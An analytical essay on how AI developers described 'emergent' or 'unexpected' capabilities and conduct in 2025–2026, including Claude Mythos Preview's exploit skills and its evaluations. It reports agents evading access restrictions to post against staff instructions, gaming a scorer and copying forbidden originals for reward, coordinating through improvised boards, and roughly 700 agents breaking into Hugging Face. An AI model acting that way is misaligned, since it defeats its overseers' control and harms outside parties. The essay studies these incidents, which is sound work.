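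In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began to imitate the user's voice. This is one of two findings in the model's system card that could easily have been called "emergent" a year earlier. Nobody had intended it, so it fits the untargeted sense of the word, but OpenAI called it unintentional and added a program that ends the conversation when the voice changes.

Scores on school science questions translated into Amharic also rose steeply, from 6.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 27.4% for GPT-4 and 71.4% for GPT-4o. (OpenAI's text gives the first and last of these figures for Hausa, but its table lists them under Amharic.) GPT-4o mini, presumably a much smaller model than GPT-4, scored 42.7%, so size can't fully explain the rise. OpenAI wrote only that accuracy had "jumped".

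### Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public, largely because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and developing exploits (working ways to use them). Anthropic gave the model to companies and organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair the flaws first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "a striking leap" in cyber capabilities over earlier models.

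Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the programme for defenders, describes the model's cyber capabilities as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". The company's security researchers went further on their own blog. According to a personal blog post, *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), they said that Anthropic had not explicitly trained these capabilities and called them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

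This account contains a claim about what the training aimed at and a claim about what caused the ability. The first is a claim in the untargeted sense. (The announcement also mentions "the emergence of these cyber capabilities" as a reason for the United States to keep its lead in AI, but there the word means only that they now exist.)

Anthropic's claim about its aims is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. In the system card, Anthropic describes the training data as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It doesn't say whether any of the private datasets contained security exercises. The public web contains a lot about security, including published descriptions of old vulnerabilities. So the claim can't mean "untargeted" in the strictest sense, which is that the model had seen nothing relevant.

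Training a model on code does not "explicitly" train it to carry out attacks, but it covers many of the same skills. A programmer who repairs a flaw has to find it first and understand what it would let somebody do. According to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers attribute the model's greater skill at both patching and exploiting flaws to the same improvements.

Some reports omitted Anthropic's qualification. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Anthropic "didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks". That is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's, which doesn't rule out training on security-related tasks such as writing patches. *60 Minutes* had exaggerated Google's claim about Bengali in much the same way.

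### Was it a surprise?

Anthropic's claim that skill at coding brings skill at hacking makes the model's hacking ability look more foreseeable, because anyone who expected the next model to be a better programmer should also have expected it to be a better hacker. The company's 2024 safety policy had listed sophisticated cyberattacks among the capabilities to keep investigating. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found real vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser and exploited them twice in several hundred attempts.

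Anthropic also saw signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable in general. It was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, the first of its kind at the company, before letting employees use an early version widely. But it has published no forecast of the model's cyber scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the results exceeded its expectations. In the system card's cyber chapter, Anthropic uses "Surprisingly" to introduce only one result, that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better on a test after the testers removed the two most useful flaws.

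The evidence for the causal claim is thin. In the announcement, Anthropic supports it by showing that the model also has the highest scores on several coding tests. This is consistent with the claim, but the model would probably have high coding scores even if Anthropic had also trained it on attacks. A better test would compare several models with equal coding scores and check whether their cyber scores also match. Better still, a developer could train two small models on the same code, leave the security material out of one model's training data, and compare their cyber scores.

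Anthropic withheld the model because of an ability that it had monitored for years without setting a binding threshold for it. The company states in a footnote that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this decision.

### Six more steps, or three complete attacks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, provides the best outside evidence on how sudden the advance was. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, never completed it.

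The rate of complete attacks rose from zero with Opus 4.6 to 30% with Mythos Preview. The increase looks much smaller when measured by the average number of steps completed, which rose from 16 of 32 (50%) to 22 (69%). The dispute over exact-match scores in arithmetic is about the same difference, between counting only fully correct answers and counting correct digits.

Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, mostly because three of its ten attempts completed the attack. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 steps in total. The three complete attacks account for 96 of them, which leaves 124 for the other seven attempts, or about 18 each. That is only about two steps more than Opus 4.6's average.

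If all the steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 completed steps implies that the model gets past each step about 95.3% of the time, and an average of 22 implies about 97.6%. Between those averages, the failure rate per step halves and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from about 22% to 46%.

On these assumptions, Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten attempts. It may have been unlucky, since a model with a 22% chance of finishing will fail ten times in a row about 8% of the time. Or some steps may be much harder than the rest, so most attempts stop at the same few places. AISI reports something like this for a second simulation, of an industrial plant, in which Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network. Either way, someone who tracked the steps completed would have known that a complete attack was probably close,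 even though the count of complete attacks was still zero.

Ten attempts per model is also a very small sample. If the two models had been equally good, and three of their twenty attempts had succeeded, all three successes would have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten by chance. The rise in complete attacks was therefore suggestive when AISI first published it, and the evidence became much firmer a month later. AISI tested a newer snapshot of the model, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

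None of this is evidence for the sharp scaling sense, because Anthropic gives no model sizes in the system card. The newer snapshot came from a different point in the same model's training, so a larger size is unlikely to explain its better results. The results also depended on how much text the models could process in an attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that, so with a lower limit Mythos Preview might never have finished either. The evidence supports the narrower claim that complete attacks appeared abruptly between two successive releases at that limit.

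### The same advance under other scores

The results of Anthropic's own tests also depend on how they are scored. In the Firefox test, each model had 250 attempts to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. *How scary is Claude Mythos*, a summary of Anthropic's documents, puts the success rate at about 1% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an article by Anthropic's security researchers, describes two more tests. ExploitGym has 898 known vulnerabilities in widely used software, and ExploitBench has 41, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

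| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI network: average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| AISI network: complete attacks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Firefox: flaws the model could use for full control | 1, unreliably | 4 |
| Firefox: successful attempts | about 1% | 72% |
| ExploitGym: successes with any flaw | 36 | 226 |
| ExploitGym: successes with the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |
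| ExploitBench: full control | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

The Firefox result is the most dramatic in the table and needs the most careful interpretation. A model could choose which flaw to exploit, and Anthropic found that almost every successful attempt used the same two. The total of about 180 successes therefore mainly shows that Mythos Preview could exploit those two flaws very reliably. The number of different flaws it could exploit rose from one to four, which is also a large gain, but an organisation deciding how quickly to repair its software would draw different conclusions from that number than from the total number of successes.

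In ExploitGym, the improvement is more than tenfold if the model has to use the intended flaw and about sixfold if any flaw counts. Both scores are all-or-nothing, so even a slightly different definition of success changes how large the improvement appears.

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress by dividing the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 abilities at five levels, from triggering the flaw to taking full control. According to Cheng and colleagues, every model could trigger the flaws, and Opus 4.6 was the first in Anthropic's series to get any further. They found a "capability cliff" at the next level, which only Mythos Preview passed reliably, doing so in more than half of the 41 cases.

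The jump remains even with partial credit, which counts against the view that sudden advances are always an effect of the scoring. But the "cliff" is a steep rise in the difficulty of the task, and the results don't show how steeply ability rises with a model's size. Opus 4.6 had just reached the level below in February 2026, so a developer with this benchmark could have seen that the next level was the one to watch, but the benchmark didn't exist yet. Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploits was hard enough to measure it.

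Other observers put the beginning earlier. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that models already had sophisticated cyber capabilities throughout 2025 and calls Opus 4.6 a notable jump in its own right. AISI's tests of single skills also support an earlier date. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

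### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI models, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group separated two abilities that Anthropic had announced together. It found a large advance in developing exploits but was unsure how much better Mythos Preview is at finding vulnerabilities.

Across 21 well-known organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may partly reflect spending rather than a new capability. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to finding vulnerabilities, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. The security company AISLE claims that even some small, freely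 available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a publicised flaw is probably easier than finding it, however, so this is only limited evidence that those models could have found the flaws themselves.

The software library curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools.

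Part of what looked like a new ability may therefore be emergent only in the sense of being newly observed. If so, withholding Mythos Preview gives less protection than it seems to, because older, publicly available models already have some of the same ability. Software companies would also have reason to run those models on their own code instead of waiting for access to the new one. The advance in exploits is harder to explain this way, because researchers ran old and new models on the same tasks and the old ones mostly failed.

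### A steady average and an early arrival

Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cyber tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5 months). AISI similarly reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that two models had exceeded the trend in its own measurements.

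Overall progress stayed much closer to expectations. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines tests from many fields, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The increase was about 16 points a year, while Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14.

This looks like the pattern Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022, in which average progress is predictable but progress in particular fields can be surprising. For example, if one field out of twenty is seven months ahead of schedule and the others are on time, the average is only about ten days ahead.

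But the comparison is limited, because the worry in 2022 was that developers would not know which ability to look for. By 2026 they did know, AISI had been tracking the ability since 2023, and the trend was already steep. The results came earlier than the trend implied, but Epoch AI drew its trend line after the results were in, so "seven months ahead" doesn't measure the error in a forecast made beforehand.

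Anthropic built its own version of Epoch AI's index of general ability, mostly from internal tests, and found that its models' progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the later one. It warns that the error bars are large because few tests are hard enough to measure the new model. If general ability rose unusually fast in the same model as cyber ability, that gives some support to Anthropic's claim that the cyber ability followed from the general improvement.

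Whether this broke the general trend depends on which models are compared. The writer Ramez Naam, cited in Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, finds that Mythos Preview breaks the trend of Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all companies, because Claude models had been behind OpenAI's and were now slightly ahead. Zvi counts it as a break because he thinks Claude should be compared with Claude. He also notes that Mythos is larger than its predecessors, and that a larger model should land above a trend drawn through smaller ones. This would be an argument for the scale-threshold sense of "emergent", but Anthropic has not published the models' sizes.

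A seven-month lead also means that others should catch up fairly soon. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models with similar abilities to become widely available within six to twelve months. By then Anthropic had begun to limit access to the ability. According to its updated announcement, it opened an expanded programme for qualifying security professionals on 6 October 2026. They can apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer automatic blocks, to models including Claude Mythos 5.1.

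### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI has used more cautious words for abilities it was unsure about. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and treated the model's biology capability as "High" as a precaution. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the February 2026 system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it took the same precaution for cybersecurity.

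On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* identified the model as OpenAI's first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later but reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

"Cannot rule out" describes how much OpenAI's tests could establish. It isn't a claim of emergence in any of the five senses, because it doesn't indicate how an ability arose, whether it rose steeply or whether the training aimed at it. Suppose that a developer considers a 50% success rate on some task dangerous, and that its model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 12% to 54% (a 95% confidence interval), so the developer can't rule out a dangerous rate. If the same model instead succeeds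 in 60 of 200 attempts, the range narrows to about 24% to 37%, and the developer can rule it out.

If a test is too easy, repeating it doesn't reveal the limit of a model's ability. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 hacking challenges from Cybench, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts. The perfect score shows only a minimum level of hacking ability.

Anthropic also had difficulty showing that its models were below its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI research. Its recent models had all passed nearly all the automated tests it once used to show that a model was too weak to reach the threshold. It concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model", and based this mainly on its employees' daily experience with the model. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace a junior researcher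 or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of being able to after three months' work on the tools around it.

Doubt of this kind is a good reason for precautions, but it can make the labels a misleading measure of progress. OpenAI's models went from "High" to "Critical" in cybersecurity in about seven months, but OpenAI applied the first label as a precaution. If GPT-5.3-Codex was in fact below the High level, the ability rose faster than those dates suggest. It rose more slowly if an earlier model had already crossed that level unnoticed. Either may be true, because the dates record when OpenAI assigned the labels. Measuring how fast the ability rose would require scores from the same tests on every model in between.

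## Unintended conduct that developers called emergent or unexpected, 2025 and 2026

In 2022 and 2023, developers mostly used "emergent" for things a model could do when asked. From 2025 they also used the word, along with "unexpected" and "unintended", for things models did without being asked. Claims about unrequested behavior need different evidence, because how often it occurs depends heavily on the model's instructions, its tools and the rest of the conversation.

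### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model's system card has a chapter on welfare, which deals with the possibility that a model has experiences that matter morally. For this chapter, researchers let two copies of the model talk to each other. According to extracts in The Memo's *Special edition* (2025), the copies drifted towards profuse gratitude and then joyful spiritual or meditative language.

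In open-ended conversations, two copies of Claude 4 tend to drift toward the subject of consciousness, and some of these conversations end in blissful strings of emoji. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The model's system card calls it a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" that "emerged without intentional training for such behaviors". *Claude 4*, an online guide to the model, puts the frequency at 90–100% of such conversations. The figure depends heavily on what the researchers counted, since far more conversations will touch on consciousness than will end in emoji.

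In its words about training, Anthropic claims that the behaviour was untargeted. The important word is "intentional", which leaves open whether training contributed to the behaviour. A developer that trains a model to be warm and to build on what the other speaker has just said might get this result without ever thinking of it.

What was unexpected is less clear. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman said that he and his colleague Kyle Fish had already seen "some of this behavior floating around the internet", though they weren't sure what those transcripts were. Anthropic also reports the same attractor in other Claude models. So the behaviour was probably not new to the researchers, and they may have been surprised mainly by its strength, but outsiders can't tell without a record of what they expected.

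The interaction sense fits at least as well as the untargeted one. Suppose each reply is 10% more effusive than the message it answers. After five replies the conversation is 1.6 times as effusive as at the start, which few readers would notice, but after thirty it is more than 17 times as effusive. A person would normally break the loop by changing the subject, but two copies of a model with the same tendency and no task won't. A tester who looked only at single replies would have seen mild friendliness and found nothing to report.

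Some readers took the finding as more than a description of the models' conduct. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) introduced it by saying that big AI companies had until then been wary of claiming that their models have spirituality, but Anthropic had described only what the models wrote.

### "Emergent misalignment"

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues gave "emergent" another use, applying it to misalignment, which means that a model acts against what its developers or users want. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they fine-tuned well-behaved models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling replies to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

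The researchers also tried fine-tuning on secure code, which did not have this effect, so the cause wasn't fine-tuning on code as such. Fine-tuning on insecure code that was presented as educational didn't have the effect either, which suggests that the flaws in the code mattered less than what the examples implied about whoever was writing them. A programmer can help a student by showing them the same security hole that would harm a customer if slipped into a product. This result is roughly what one would expect from Andreas's argument that a model infers what sort of person is writing, since training on the work of a careless or malicious writer may then change more than the model's code.

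"Emergent" here means that narrow training produced broad misbehaviour. This is a fairly precise version of the untargeted sense, because the researchers knew exactly what the fine-tuning had aimed at. The phrase caught on, and both OpenAI, in June 2025, and Anthropic, in a November 2025 study of reward hacking, did follow-up work. The term does not imply anything about model size, but a reader who knew it only from the literature on scaling could easily suppose that these studies concerned something that appears in models above a certain size.

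The finding implies that a developer can't limit its safety tests to the subject of the latest training. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on code should also check how the model responds to requests for marriage advice.

### A model that didn't give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods and had let some of its staff use. The post reports "novel failures" that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

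In one case, staff told the model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the experiment's public instructions asked for results on the website GitHub. The model followed the public instructions. It spent an hour looking for a way past the restrictions on its access, found one and posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. Finding a way past them took capability, but much of the change was in conduct, since models that give up early don't show whether they could have succeeded with more time.

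OpenAI uses "emerge" in this post only as an ordinary verb, for problems that show up in use. It mostly calls the actions "unwanted", without suggesting where they came from. It uses "novel" to mean newly observed, and adds that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is surely true, but it is about all future models and doesn't show whether OpenAI could have anticipated a particular failure in this one.

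### The Hugging Face incident

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It disclosed this the next day. According to its August technical report, OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, the test of exploits described earlier, on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model it did not intend to release. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent (a copy of a model that can run commands and use tools) was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

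Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main board began when an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where others could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting.

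Impossible tasks were a major cause of the incident. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there if no model had ever solved it.

OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model classified the agents' reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. The agents had already worked out answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly assumed that it would also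 check how they had got them.

The table lists the main wordings in the 2026 documents.

| Document | Wording | What it refers to | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | "novel failures" | Actions that existing tests had missed | Newly observed |
| OpenAI, August | "emergent 'message board'" | Separate notes that added up to a shared channel | Interaction |
| OpenAI, August | "emergent capabilities" | Something OpenAI reviewed after the incident | Unclear |
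| OpenAI, August | "unintended" | The models' actions | Untargeted |
| OpenAI, August | "unexpected coordination" | Cooperation between runs that should have been separate | Interaction, plus a claim of surprise |
| OpenAI, August | "rare and unexpected confluence of events" | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents | A claim of surprise |
| OpenAI, August | Behaviour can "emerge in novel forms" | Conduct that fits no existing type of incident | Newly observed |
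| Wijk and colleagues | "coordinated", "collective" | The agents' joint projects | Interaction |

In its summary of the findings, OpenAI also called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which describes them without claiming that anyone was surprised.

### What the agents could only do together

"Emergent" describes the message board well, because no agent set out to build a forum for 1,200 users. One agent left a note, others found it and replied, and customs developed. On 9 July, for example, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long to read. This time other agents adopted the idea, and at least one copied it after looking at an existing mailbox.

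Wijk and colleagues think that the agents together achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. They concede that this is hard to establish without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. No experiment is necessary for one kind of project, though, because only other agents could benefit from it. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn what the scorer does next. Some agents therefore left behind small programs that would report on the scorer to the others.

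This conduct would not have appeared in a test of one agent alone. It is much stronger evidence for the interaction sense of "emergent" than the economic examples in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, which came from research on other systems.

The records behind all these findings were so long that AI models did most of the reading, and Wijk and colleagues warn that the models may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

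### Unintended but reinforced

OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended. It also reports that it had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. In that training, agents could use an official tool to divide up work and exchange information. When OpenAI later searched the model's written reasoning from training, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised other channels. Training had then reinforced this habit. OpenAI believes the habit began as a generalisation from the collaboration training.

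An agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. It earned the full reward, which made such conduct more likely in future. OpenAI found that probing of systems outside the task and this general kind of cheating both increased during training.

"Unintended" accurately describes OpenAI's aims, but training still reinforced the conduct, because a reward can reinforce conduct that the developer never meant to encourage. The untargeted sense of "emergent" covers this kind of conduct as well as conduct that was never rewarded, so it is a poor guide to what a developer should do. The developer can start by correcting the reward if it reinforced the conduct, but may otherwise have to look for the cause in the pre-training data or in how the model generalises.

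This account rests on OpenAI's own analysis. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had proposed in July that an investigation of such an incident should ask whether the misbehaviour emerged "suddenly or unexpectedly". Wijk and colleagues could not answer that question because the scope agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose in training.

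Conduct also changes with the setting. In experiments it calls preliminary, OpenAI later found that the agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Few capabilities would shrink that much because of a change of instructions, and a developer that had tested only the public setup would have judged the model very differently.

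### Surprise about kind, timing and degree

The agents of July 2026 did much of what OpenAI had feared in the GPT-4 system card three years earlier. They ran joint projects for days, collected passwords, gained access to other people's computers, and took on aims that no one had given them. It is questionable whether a developer can call such conduct unexpected after publishing a description of it.

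A developer can anticipate a kind of incident and still be surprised by when it happens or how severe it is.

This kind of conduct was mostly unsurprising. Besides OpenAI's own list, Steinhardt had written in 2023 that he thought future models would probably hack their rewards, and Anthropic had warned that year that the behaviour of many cooperating AI systems would be difficult to predict. OpenAI had also seen similar conduct before the attack. The long-running model described in its July post had tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and OpenAI had restored access to that model "several weeks" before 20 July, after dealing with its failures.

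The works that OpenAI cited in 2023 argued that an AI system with almost any goal would want to avoid being switched off. Some of the agents' conduct in July 2026 does not fit that theory so well. Several agents volunteered for experiments that might wreck their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One called the sacrifice "rational" in its reasoning. Many of these agents had less to lose, because they had little time left or had written that their own attempts were already spoiled. Even so, people who had prepared for agents that each protect themselves would not have been looking for this behavior.

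Surprise about timing is harder to assess, because the GPT-4 system card contained no dates. A forecast that something may happen some day can't turn out early or late. The records inside OpenAI are more useful:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message asking others for help |
| 26 May or thereabouts | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
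| 27 June | Staff who respond to an alert find the board, and the advice is that they needn't stop the test |
| 5 July | After a breakdown, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the service they were using and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards on the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |

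An internal team therefore knew about the board about six weeks before the attack. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create such boards since at least May. If OpenAI had asked those researchers, before restarting the tests on 7 July, how likely the agents were to build another board, the researchers would presumably have given a high figure. The agents built one in about a day. The coordination may well have been unexpected in May, but it is difficult to justify calling it unexpected in July.

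OpenAI has a better case for being surprised by how far the agents went. Nothing in the timetable implies that 700 agents would join an attack on another company. The outside investigators study such risks for a living, and one of them called the incident "absolutely wild" in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Yet OpenAI's own data also contained a warning that the conduct was becoming more serious. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data that agents should not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI made this count only after the incident. To use invented numbers, if 20 runs in every thousand involved such communication throughout training, and the serious cases among them rose from 1 to 10, someone tracking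 only the total would miss a tenfold increase in serious cases.

The conditions that OpenAI lists in its "rare and unexpected confluence of events" are not independent. If three conditions were independent and each occurred one time in ten, all three would coincide one time in a thousand. But an impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to keep searching, and agents found the board by searching. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks may be impossible.

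Conduct that is rare in a single agent can also become likely when there are very many agents. The tests that began on 7 July involved at least tens of thousands. As an illustration, if one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, the chance that at least one of 30,000 will do so is about 95%. If the public product's instructions made each agent a hundred times less likely to start one, the chance would fall to about 3%. A developer that tests a few hundred agents and sees no such conduct has therefore learned very little about what 30,000 will do.

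### Does the wording excuse the developer?

It is reasonable to object that words like "emergent", "unexpected" and "byproduct", in a company's report on its own accident, make the event sound as if it simply happened. OpenAI chose the training, set the tasks, switched off safeguards and restarted the tests, and none of these words refers to a decision. Axios summarised the same technical report in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), writing that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Readers told what the company did will ask different questions from readers told about a rare confluence.

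A developer that didn't expect something should still be able to admit it. If OpenAI had described the agents' conduct as a known hazard that it was managing, the report would have been more reassuring but less honest. OpenAI also supplied much of the evidence against its own wording, including the dates of the missed signals and the finding that training had reinforced the conduct. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew while drafting their report that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. Critics who treat every admission of surprise as an excuse could have the same effect.

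Both views are partly right, because the report uses "unexpected" in two ways. The word candidly describes what people at OpenAI knew, but it is a weak explanation of why the incident happened, since responsibility depends less on what a company expected than on what it had good reason to expect. By that standard, OpenAI can reasonably say it was surprised by the scale of the attack. It has much less excuse for being surprised that the agents built another message board in July, after building one in May and using one in June.

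Conduct can surprise some of a developer's staff and not others. OpenAI writes that in early July the existence of the board, and the significance of the messages between agents, were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The staff who had seen it in May and June could hardly have found it unexpected by then. The failure was in passing information from them to people who could have kept the tests switched off, and better prediction of model behaviour would not have fixed that.

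OpenAI now plans to require staff to report certain behaviour, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, to people with the authority to stop a test. If such coordination happens again, OpenAI may still be surprised by when it happens or how much damage it does, but its own procedures will already list the behaviour.
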